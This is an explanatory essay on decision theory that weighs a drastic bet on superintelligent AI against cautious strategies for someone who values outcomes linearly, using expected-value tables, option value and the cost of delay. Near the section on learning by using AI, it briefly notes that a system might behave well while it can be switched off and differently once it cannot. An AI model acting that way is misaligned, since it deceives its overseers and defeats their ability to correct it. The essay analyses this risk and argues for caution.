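# Why someone who values outcomes linearly may still choose cautious AI strategies

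## What does it mean to value outcomes linearly, and why does it seem to favour gambling?

One drastic bet would be for a government or company to rush to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outstrips human abilities, and give it wide control. That might lead to a future close to the best humanity could ever reach, but it might also lead to extinction or a lasting tyranny, which nobody could undo. A cautious strategy makes a decent future likely and avoids irreversible steps where it can, but it seems to give up most of the chance at the very best future.

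Which of the two someone should prefer depends partly on facts that nobody yet knows, such as how hard it is to control such systems, and partly on how that person values outcomes. To most people, a free and flourishing society on Earth is most of what anyone could hope for, and risking it for something grander seems reckless. Total utilitarians, by contrast, hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so if one happy world is good, a thousand equally happy worlds are a thousand times as good. This seems to imply that they should accept a large risk of losing the one world for a good chance of the thousand.

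### Prospects and their values

Philosophers use the word "prospect" for a set of possible outcomes whose probabilities sum to 1. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. A prospect with a 30% chance of something worth 10 and a 70% chance of something worth 2 has an expected value of 3 + 1.4 = 4.4.

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay that the philosopher MacAskill (2025) co-wrote with Fin Moorhouse for *Better Futures*, a series on the long-run future, defines a scale for the value of outcomes. Extinction has the value 0, and the best feasible future, which humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well (at the 99.99th percentile), has the value 1. The value of any other future F is the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, it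 would be just acceptable to stake a society worth 0.8 on a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. The method assumes that betterness obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as that any two prospects are comparable. Because the scale is defined by gambles, each number already reflects how good the outcome is as a stake in a gamble.

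Views then differ over how value grows with resources, meaning the matter, energy, space and time that a civilisation has at its disposal. On a linear valuation, twice the resources put to the best use are worth twice as much, at any scale. On a concave valuation each further unit adds less than the one before. A bounded valuation has a fixed ceiling that no outcome can exceed, however large or good. Simple formulas show the three shapes:

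| Units of resources, put to the best use | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (value = units) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Concave, no ceiling (square root of units) | 0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 31.6 |
| Bounded, ceiling of 1 (units ÷ (units + 10)) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The effect of bounding value depends heavily on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value is close to linear over the range humans can affect. Bounded views differ from linear ones in practice only if they put a fairly low ceiling on what humanity itself can add.

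Now compare two options.

- Option A: 10 units for certain.
- Option B: a 50% chance of 20 units and a 50% chance of nothing.

A and B both have a mean of 10 units, so both are worth 10 on the linear valuation, and the linear valuer has no preference between them. On the square-root valuation, which is concave, A is worth 3.2 and B only 2.2; on the bounded one, A is worth 0.50 and B 0.33. Spread in itself lowers an option's value on these two valuations, but neither lowers nor raises it on the linear one. Spread raises an option's value on a convex valuation, where each further unit adds more than the last, but MacAskill and Moorhouse set such views aside as very implausible.

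Because a linear valuer is indifferent to risk itself, pointing out that a plan is risky or could lead to terrible losses won't persuade them if the expected value already accounts for those losses. An argument for caution has to show that the drastic bet is worth less on average than it looks, or that the cautious option is worth more.

### The case for the bet

The case for the bet starts with the size of the cosmos. A civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, if value is linear, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what the best feasible future would, assuming the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to very good use. Even a universe full of free and contented people could fall well short of the best, because the best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit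 than ordinary good uses, much as a few experiences in a life seem to outweigh long stretches of the rest.

On that scale, a good future confined to our solar system has almost no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia, a flourishing society that never leaves the solar system, and compare a guarantee of it with a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. The reachable universe holds about 10²² stars, so a society around one of them has about 10⁻²² of the possible value, even if it uses its star perfectly. If value is linear, a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future is therefore better than the guarantee by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Most people recoil from this conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill feel some of that reaction too, and treat it as one reason people want a bounded view.

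A related argument concerns AI directly, and its conclusion is that the chance of utopia matters more than the chance of doom. Sort the futures that might follow advanced AI into doom, an ordinary good future and utopia, where utopia means a cosmos put wholly to its best use. The ordinary future can be generous. Suppose that humans fill every reachable galaxy, with ten billion happy people around each star. One rough estimate from a discussion among effective altruists (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) is that an AI spending every joule on good experiences would still produce at least 10¹⁵ times more. Write ε for the tiny relative value of the ordinary future, and the sum is

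expected value = P(utopia) × 1 + P(ordinary) × ε + P(doom) × 0 ≈ P(utopia).

Someone who values outcomes linearly will therefore prefer whichever AI strategy has the higher chance of utopia. The chance of doom matters to them only because doom rules out utopia.

MacAskill does a similar calculation in the opening essay of the series. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future will, on average, be 10% as good as it could be. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of such a future, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead add 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill uses this to argue that improving the future is a comparable priority to preventing catastrophe. He considers the strongest objection to be doubt about whether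 anyone can do such work effectively. His argument stops well short of recommending that anyone gamble with survival, but it's easy to see how someone could draw that conclusion from it.

The argument has two weaknesses. It leaves out futures worse than extinction, which subtract from the total and which a reckless strategy may make more likely. It also treats the ordinary good future as an end state. If an ordinary future has a fair chance of becoming a utopia later, a cautious strategy also contributes to P(utopia), and the formula omits that contribution.

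The willingness to bet is not only a theorist's construction. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an interview from 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX whether a Benthamite, a utilitarian in the line of Jeremy Bentham, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it. Cowen then offered a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. One round has a mean of 1.02 Earths against the present 1, so a linear valuer plays. After ten rounds the mean has risen to about 1.22 Earths, made up of a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of nothing at all. Cowen suggested that this was a route to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied: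 "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." (The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a game with infinite expected winnings that nearly always pays out very little.)

He did add the good caveat that the two Earths would have to lie in universes that don't interact. Otherwise our descendants might have settled the other planet anyway, and a copy of Earth there would not double the value. Even though the thought experiment was built to favour the gamble, a committed linear valuer first checked whether the prize was as large as it sounded. He also asked how anyone would know that this was the game on offer before he accepted the hypothetical.

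Critics think the same reasoning could guide real decisions about AI. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers that is hostile to utilitarianism, argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, and that some of them might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a near-maximum sum of wellbeing. It describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control of society and utilitarian staff defy the vote by releasing AIs that share their values. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, and its evidence about how they would act is thin. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, but it mostly infers what people would do from what a theory ranks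 highest.

That inference has a gap. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note in discussing the 0.001% gamble, a linear view is a view about which prospects are better, and it does not by itself oblige anyone to choose the better one. Someone can hold the linear view and also accept a prohibition on fanatical gambles, or a duty not to risk other people's lives without their consent. The puzzle may never arise for such a person, but it remains for someone who has no such commitments and simply wants the best expected result.

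### A worked example

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between two strategies, though they use it to compare ways of weighing moral views against one another. The safety-focused strategy probably leads to a common-sense utopia. The upside-focused strategy has a good chance of leading to the best feasible future, but also a substantial chance of disaster.

| Outcome | Chance, safety-focused | Chance, upside-focused | Linear value | Bounded value |
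|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 5% | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% | −1 | −1 |

The bounded view in the last column has a floor as well as a ceiling, and dystopia takes the value they assign to the worst feasible future. The following sums are worked from their tables:

- On linear value, the safety-focused option scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.05. The upside-focused option scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
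- On bounded value, the safety-focused option scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. The upside-focused option again scores 0.6.

So the bounded valuer rates safety moderately higher than the bet, while the linear valuer rates the bet twelve times as high as safety. They agree about every probability and disagree only about the value of the common-sense utopia.

The linear value of 0.0001 is a placeholder for some small positive number, not a measurement. It is far too high if a common-sense utopia uses one star out of 10²². Taken literally, it would even make the guaranteed utopia ten times better than the 0.001% gamble. This doesn't affect the example, since a smaller figure would still leave the safety-focused option at 0.05.

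The −1 for dystopia matters more. It makes the worst feasible future exactly as bad as the best is good. If dystopia were worth about −6.5, the two options would tie even on linear value, and anything worse would favour safety. A value of −6.5 is not outlandish, since MacAskill reports a personal estimate, from draft work, that bads such as suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. But that estimate comes from weighing several moral views together, and a linear valuer may reject it. The example is therefore most useful with the −1 unchanged, because caution must then be justified without giving bad outcomes extra weight.

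### Curvature, decision rules and plain carefulness

People call someone "risk-averse" if they value each additional gain less than the last, if they follow a decision rule that penalises spread in the possible outcomes, or if they are merely careful. The person in the running example may be careful but is not risk-averse in the first two senses.

Curvature is the most familiar of these, and it can come either from how resources turn into outcomes or from how the agent values those outcomes. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory forum essay, defines a function from the resources an agent controls to the goodness of the outcome the agent could attain with them, and equates concavity with a reduced appetite for variance. Its general reason for expecting most agents to be concave is that they do the best thing available at each stage, so the best projects run out. Because this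 reason concerns the available projects, it would also hold for someone who thought two happy worlds exactly twice as good as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same distinction. They argue that at familiar scales most goods have diminishing returns as means to something else, whereas linear value concerns the worth of what those goods finally bring about.

Someone who values outcomes linearly can therefore still be cautious about money. Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, considers a donor who can have either $1 billion to give away for certain or a 10% chance of $15 billion. The gamble yields more money on average, $1.5 billion. But a foundation with $15 billion would supply most of the funding in a small field such as the reduction of existential risk, and would multiply the field's resources by between two and five. Its last grants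 would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. For the gamble to break even, the $15 billion would have to do at least two-thirds as much good per dollar, on average, as the $1 billion. Wiblin leans towards the certain $1 billion, but would choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because even $15 million is less than 1% of the field's resources.

How fast the returns to money fall is an empirical question, and someone who values outcomes linearly could take or refuse the chance of $15 billion depending on the answer. A reader of the post argued that altruists should probably take it. Influence over AI may also have diminishing returns, since a first seat at the negotiating table may well do more good than a fifth. Valuing outcomes linearly doesn't require treating money or influence as linearly valuable, and someone who stakes either on that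 basis is making a mistake about the world.

This kind of curvature might also appear at cosmic scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a classical utilitarian might aim to maximise the chance of producing an infinite amount of value. They would try the most promising avenues first, so each further galaxy would add less to that chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the idea open. Outside such cases, they treat returns at the largest scales as roughly constant because the universe is much the same everywhere. The running example uses the same assumption.

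A risk-averse decision rule can reject a gamble even when value is linear. One such rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Option B above, with its even chances of 20 units and nothing, then scores 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the sure 10 units rank higher. But in the running example, this rule doesn't lead a linear valuer to caution about AI. The upside-focused option scores −1 + 0.81 + 0.49 = 0.30, and the safety-focused option scores about 0.003. The safety-focused option scores so low because it has only a one-in-twenty chance of producing the only outcome a linear valuer considers worth much, and the rule heavily discounts unlikely gains. A harsher rule, with fourth powers in place of squares, does reverse the ranking, but it does so because of the 10% chance of dystopia.

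Such rules can also favour hastening human extinction over preventing it, if they give enough extra weight to the worst possibilities. Pettigrew (2022) observes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. Risk aversion is therefore a poor basis for trying to keep humanity alive.

Someone who values outcomes linearly maximises expected value and doesn't mind how widely the outcomes are spread, so they will choose a cautious AI strategy if it has the higher mean. They need neither a curved valuation nor a special rule to justify caution. Similarly, a haulage firm that cares only about average profit still services its lorries, because breakdowns cost more than servicing.

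In the running example, the expected values could change in two obvious places. One is q, the chance that a common-sense utopia later develops into the best feasible future. The calculation above sets q to zero, so the society stays permanently around one star and is worth 0.0001. If q is above zero, the safety-focused option is worth about 0.05 + 0.9q, which exceeds 0.6 once q passes about 0.61.

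The other number is P, the chance that the drastic bet reaches the best feasible future, which starts at 0.70. If the true figure is lower, and the lost probability goes to extinction while the chance of dystopia stays at 10%, the bet is worth P − 0.1. It equals the safety-focused option in value when P is about 0.15 and the chance of extinction is 75%. Each threshold assumes that the other number keeps its original value, and smaller shifts in both could also make the options equal. Changing only one number requires a large shift. Either a modest utopia must be more likely than not to grow into the best feasible future, or P must be nearly four-fifths lower than its starting value.

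## Why would someone indifferent to risk pay to wait and learn?

The worked example compares two strategies as if someone had to choose one permanently, using only what is known today. A government or company could also wait some years, study the problem and then decide. It isn't obvious that waiting is worth anything to someone who doesn't mind risk. In 1974, economists thinking about wild land and motorways worked out the answer for a simple case.

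### The irreversibility effect

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a tract of wilderness when nobody can restore it afterwards and its value intact is still uncertain. A common illustration is a dam that would flood a valley. Cost-benefit analysts usually replace each uncertain benefit with its average and recommend building if the total favours it. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method leads to building too often if better estimates will arrive later. Waiting lets a planner learn more about the valley's value and still build the dam if that value turns out to be low, whereas a planner who has already built can't act on news that the valley was precious. Graham-Tomasi (1993) stresses in *Quasi-Option Value* that their result assumes risk neutrality.

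Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, drew the same lesson from a ring road around Paris. The planners had to choose between preserving public forests and destroying them for the road. Going by averages, they might have chosen a cheaper or shorter route through the trees, even though the forests' future value to the city was a guess. But if they preserved the forests, they could still fell them ten years later, whereas felled forests would not have grown back by then. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if they are risk-neutral. He also tried to estimate the size of this bias.

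Economists call this the irreversibility effect. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that irreversibility has degrees. After a primary forest is cleared, for example, a secondary forest may grow back that looks much the same but has a different ecology. Extinction is completely irreversible, and a tyranny equipped with advanced AI might be nearly so.

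### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove the result in *Option Value*. A tract of land is either wild (0) or developed (1) in each of two periods, and developed land stays developed. The first-period benefits, B₁(0) and B₁(1), are known. The second-period benefits, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), depend on θ, a fact not yet known, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a medicine. E[ ] is the average over the possible values of θ.

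Developing now is worth

develop now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Suppose that the planner expects to learn nothing before the second period. Leaving the land wild for now is then worth

wait, no learning = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]},

because in the second period the planner will choose whichever use has the higher average.

Now suppose that θ becomes known before the second period. This adds nothing to the value of developing now, since the planner could not act on the news. But the value of waiting becomes

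wait, learning = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

The maximum has moved inside the average, because the planner now sees θ before choosing. Whatever θ turns out to be, the better of the two uses is at least as good as a use fixed in advance. The average of the best choices is therefore at least as high as the best of the averages. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

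The value of learning before deciding is never negative, and it is positive if some possible news would change the planner's choice. Only a planner who waits receives this value, so the prospect of learning can be a reason to wait but never a reason to develop.

This proof doesn't require a dislike of risk. A linear valuer gains nothing from spread in itself, but someone who can still choose gains from it because they can accept the good surprises and decline the bad ones. Mathematically, the maximum of two quantities is a convex function, and spread raises the average of a convex function. The convexity comes from having a choice, not from how anyone values outcomes. Other things equal, the less someone knows about whether a drastic plan would work, the more they gain by finding out first.

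Fisher and Hanemann also give a partly hypothetical numerical example. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders might one day use it to grow cheaper corn. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit, and a 90% chance that developing the land would bring some benefit. The expected future benefits of development were $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so developing at once was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would have developed the land for any immediate gain.

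### How much delay is worth paying for

The same reasoning applies to a simplified choice about AI. A drastic step leads to a future worth 1 with probability 0.6 and a future worth 0 otherwise. A safe fallback is worth 0.3, which is what the safety-focused strategy in the running example would be worth if q were about 0.28. A linear valuer who must choose today takes the drastic step, because its expected value is 0.6, which is more than 0.3.

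Suppose instead that they can wait until research has shown for certain whether the step would succeed, and that the delay costs a fraction d of the value of every outcome. With probability 0.6 the news is good and they act. With probability 0.4 it is bad and they take the fallback. Waiting is worth

(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3)(1 − d) = 0.72(1 − d),

which is more than 0.6 if d is below one sixth. So someone with no aversion to risk at all would give up as much as 16% of everything to get the answer first. If a failed step could be reversed, leaving the fallback intact, acting at once would be worth 0.72 and there would be no reason to wait.

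Research on AI is unlikely to give certainty. Suppose it gives a signal that is right 80% of the time, whether the step would succeed or fail. The signal is favourable with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which raises the chance of success to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or 86%. It is unfavourable with probability 0.44, which lowers the chance of success to 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or 27%. That is just below the fallback's value of 0.3, so the linear valuer takes the step if the signal is favourable and the fallback if it is not. Before accounting for delay, this plan is worth 0.48 + 0.44 × 0.3 = 0.612. Waiting is therefore better than acting immediately only if d is below 2%.

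| How often the signal is right | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Largest d worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.720 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 0.666 | 9.9% |
| 80% | 0.612 | 2.0% |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0 |
| 50% (no information) | 0.600 | 0 |

A test that is right four times out of five delivers only a tenth of the gain from perfect information. If its accuracy falls below about 78%, the drastic step still looks better than the fallback even after an unfavourable result, so the test never changes the decision and is worth nothing. Graham-Tomasi finds a similar condition in a more general model with many periods, where the prospect of news leads to more caution only if some of the possible news would favour going ahead and some would favour holding back.

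If nobody learns anything relevant during the wait, waiting is worth only 0.6(1 − d), which is less than the value of acting now. In this model, a pause in AI development that produces no relevant information is therefore a loss.

The value of learning also depends heavily on how good the fallback is, and in the running example the fallback is worth little. If someone could learn exactly how the upside-focused strategy would end, they could switch to the safety-focused one if that outcome was extinction or dystopia. With q at zero, the safety-focused strategy has a linear value of 0.05, so the total rises from 0.6 to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. Avoiding the dystopia accounts for 0.1 of that gain, and having a fallback adds only 0.015. A warning that the bet would end in extinction would help this linear valuer little, because the alternative is worth only slightly more than extinction.

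But bad news can also help people repair a plan. If some years of research moved 5 percentage points of probability from extinction to the best feasible future, P would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 and the value of the bet from 0.6 to 0.65, even without a fallback. For a linear valuer who thinks modest futures are nearly worthless, this improvement is probably the main benefit of waiting. The two-period model leaves it out, because study in that model reveals the land's value but can't change it.

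### Two quantities called option value

Two quantities share the name "option value", and it is easy to overstate the case for waiting by quoting the wrong one. (There is also an older option value, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. It derives from risk aversion, so it gives a linear valuer no reason to wait.) Arrow and Fisher called theirs quasi-option value. In the literature on business investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined another. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the difference:

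- Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. It is the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without news.
- The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone. It is the value of the best plan when one may act now or later with news, minus the value of the best plan when one must act now or never.

In the example with perfect information, quasi-option value is 0.72(1 − d) − 0.6(1 − d), or 0.12(1 − d). The Dixit-Pindyck value is the larger of 0.6 and 0.72(1 − d), minus 0.6. The two are equal if delay is free, and they separate as it becomes costly:

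| Cost of delay, d | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.048 | Wait |
| 20% | 0.096 | 0 | Act now |

At a delay cost of 20%, quasi-option value is still positive even though waiting is a mistake. Someone who had already decided to wait would benefit from learning, but not by enough to justify waiting. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value, by contrast, always means that waiting is better than acting now.

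Someone can still reach the right decision with quasi-option value if they add what Traeger calls the simple option value, the worth of being able to act later even if no news arrives. Acting now is right only if its advantage over never acting exceeds the sum of the two option values. In the example, that advantage is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If delay reduces the payoff from acting by 10%, the option values add up to 0.108 + 0.24 = 0.348, so waiting is better. If delay reduces it by 20%, they add up to 0.096 + 0.18 = 0.276, so acting now is better.

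Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two concepts were formally equivalent. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that they are not, and then works out the general relation between them.

The value of information in the decision as a whole is how much better off the prospect of news makes someone who remains free to act at once. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value is a different quantity, bounded by this one. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information and often larger. In the example, at a delay cost of 10%, the value of information is 0.048 and quasi-option value is 0.108. At 20%, the value of information is zero and quasi-option value is 0.096. So a person who argues for a pause in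 AI development by citing only how much it would teach may overstate the benefit by more than a factor of two.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) sums this up in a rule of thumb for firms, which should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain. Whether a linear valuer should wait therefore depends heavily on the size of d.

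### What delay costs on linear value

Waiting seems at first to forgo an enormous amount of value. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that stars are burning unused while humanity stays on one planet. His larger estimate, which assumes that minds could run on computers, is that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 10²⁹ potential human lives. A utilitarian might conclude that speed matters most.

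Bostrom concludes the opposite, because the importance of a delay depends on the share of the total it wastes. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays anyone can influence last for years or decades. He estimates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The expansion of the universe gives another estimate of the loss from delay. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord puts the radius of the region that a civilisation from Earth could ever affect at about 16.5 billion light years. If a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light leaves a year later, the distance it can reach falls by about one light year, measured on today's scale. The radius therefore shrinks by one part in 16.5 billion each year, and the volume shrinks three times as fast, by about one part in 5.5 billion. About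 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and between three and four become unreachable each year. A century of delay loses about two millionths of one per cent of them.

If delay caused no other loss, even the weak signal in the worked example, which justifies losing up to 2%, would justify waiting about 100 million years. The vastness that makes the drastic bet attractive to a linear valuer also means that waiting loses very little.

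That holds only for someone who gives future value its full weight. For a person who discounts the future at 2% a year, one year of waiting uses up the whole margin that the 80% signal provides, and about nine years use up the margin from perfect information. Bostrom acknowledges that people who care mainly about those alive today also have reason to hurry, since many people now alive would die before the benefits arrived. In this respect, the linear valuer has more reason to wait than many people with more ordinary values.

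The figure for d must also cover anything that might go wrong during the wait, such as another country or company taking the drastic step first. Even a 0.1% chance of losing everything would outweigh the loss from millions of years of cosmic expansion.

### When learning favours action instead

The proof above covers a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. When intermediate amounts are possible, the prospect of news can raise or lower the first-period choice. In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a condition that indicates which, based on how the value of a little more of the first-period choice depends on later beliefs. If that marginal value is a convex function of the beliefs, better information never lowers the first-period choice, and if it is concave, better information never raises it.

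Epstein's example of saving shows how the irreversibility effect can fail. A person saves some money now and will learn next year what return it can earn after that. If they strongly prefer to consume similar amounts in each period, the prospect of learning makes them save less, even though saving keeps their options open and spending can't be undone. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, ran simulations that separated this preference for smooth consumption from risk aversion, and found that only the preference for smooth consumption causes the failure. They argue that the irreversibility effect still holds where benefits add up over time. A linear valuer does add them up, so this exception is not a serious problem for the argument.

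The effect can also fail in other ways when utility is curved. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied when scientific progress should lead people to cut back early on something that may prove toxic. Within the class of preferences they considered, it does so only if people's prudence, which governs how much they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their risk aversion. Narain and colleagues reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Either way, the condition concerns the curvature of utility, so it does not apply to someone who values outcomes linearly.

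A more serious difficulty is that caution can be irreversible too. In the valley, waiting avoids both the loss of the ecosystem and the cost of the concrete. Ha-Duong (1998) explains in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* that climate policy is different. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours early cuts in emissions. But the cuts require investments that nobody can recover if warming turns out to be mild, which favours delay. The models he surveys give different results about which consideration is stronger. William Nordhaus found that allowing for uncertainty raised the best rate of emission control by about 50%. Charles Kolstad, using a version of the same model, found that the irreversibility of investment mattered more. Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg found that near-term policy hardly changed. In Ha-Duong's own calculations, environmental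 irreversibility usually mattered more, and the option value was about half the size of the opportunity cost of early action.

Viscusi (1985) argues in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* that people should invest less at the start if they may be unable to scale the investment down later, and more if they may be unable to scale it up. When both are possible, the best initial investment could be either higher or lower.

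Caution about AI could have sunk costs of this kind. A research group that disbands may never re-form, and a licensing agency or treaty may outlast the reasons for creating it. These losses would have to be very large to matter to a linear valuer, who cares about their effect on the chance of a near-best future. A permanent ban on advanced AI might be such a case, because it would rule out the best feasible future as surely as a failed bet would. The irreversibility effect therefore supports a pause that people can end, but not a permanent ban.

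Even where option value favours caution, its size varies widely. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but made much less difference than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a small survey (158 respondents) about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation that people implicitly wanted for committing now, without another year to learn, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These figures do not carry over to AI, where even the chance that research would change the decision is hard to estimate.

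### Learning by using AI

The models so far assume that news arrives whether or not anyone acts. This seems fair for a wild plant, which botanists can study without building on its habitat. It fails for oil under a wilderness, an example from Graham-Tomasi, because nobody can learn how much oil there is without some drilling. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and illustrates it with the release of genetically modified organisms. In that case, the irreversibility effect can disappear.

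Economists have begun to apply such models to AI, and the results depend heavily on how people learn about its dangers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but carries an unknown risk of serious harm through misuse. Society learns about this risk over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the potential harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

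The argument for gradual adoption doesn't need risk aversion. A planner who counts only average output minus average damage can still gain by limiting adoption while the risk is unclear and expanding it later if the signs are good. But someone who values outcomes linearly should be careful about using the pace that is optimal in such a model. In models of economic growth, waiting is bad mostly because people forgo output in the meantime, and discounting gives the near future most of the weight. With the cosmic figures above, that forgone output is trivial compared with the permanent losses, so the same reasoning would favor a much slower start.

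Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in real use, delay postpones the discovery as well as the harm. Learning by doing then generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it later.

Gans's argument is convincing for harms that are visible and limited, such as biased lending decisions or a wave of fraud. It is much weaker for the drastic bet, because a failure that caused extinction would leave nobody to use the lesson. The argument still gives a linear valuer a reason to prefer trials that reveal a lot while committing people to little. An oil company exploring a wilderness can drill one test well before it builds a road and a pipeline. Similarly, a developer could give a new AI system narrow tasks under close supervision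 before anyone gives it wide control.

Such trials help only if success on a small scale is evidence of success on a large one. A system that behaves well while people can still switch it off might behave differently once they can't. In the worked example, if that possibility lowered the signal's accuracy from 90% to 75%, the trials would no longer justify any delay, however many the developer ran.

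## Does a cautious AI strategy keep the best futures within reach?

The planner in the two-period model waits for news and then makes the later decision, but someone who chooses a cautious AI strategy for the sake of the distant future must leave later decisions to other people or AI systems. They may want something else, or an earlier generation may already have settled the matter. In the running example, q, the chance that a common-sense utopia later develops into the best feasible future, takes these possibilities into account. The safety-focused option does as well as the drastic bet only if q is above about 0.61.

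### Four conditions

A common-sense utopia becomes the best feasible future only if

- civilisation survives until it makes the choice,
- the choice is still open by then,
- whoever holds power aims at the best outcome, and
- they are able to achieve it.

So q is a product of four probabilities:

q = P(survives) × P(stays open) × P(aims at the best) × P(achieves it),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose they are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. These are guesses for illustration, and none of them looks gloomy on its own, but they multiply to about 0.25. The safety-focused option is then worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.28. That is more than five times its value when q is zero, but still less than half of the bet's 0.6.

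| Condition made certain | q | Value of the safety-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Civilisation survives | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| The choice stays open | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Later deciders aim at the best | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They can achieve it | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Making any one condition certain is therefore not enough. If all four probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 0.88.

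The probabilities are conditional. A society that has kept its choices open for centuries probably has better institutions than most, and its leaders may be more likely than most to care about getting the future right. Someone who multiplies four separate guesses without allowing for this will underestimate q.

### How the choice could close

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could prevent some political choices from ever being reopened. Nothing in politics has lasted very long so far. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't determine what their successors would value, or had their plans upset by rivals or new inventions. Advanced AI might remove each of these limits.

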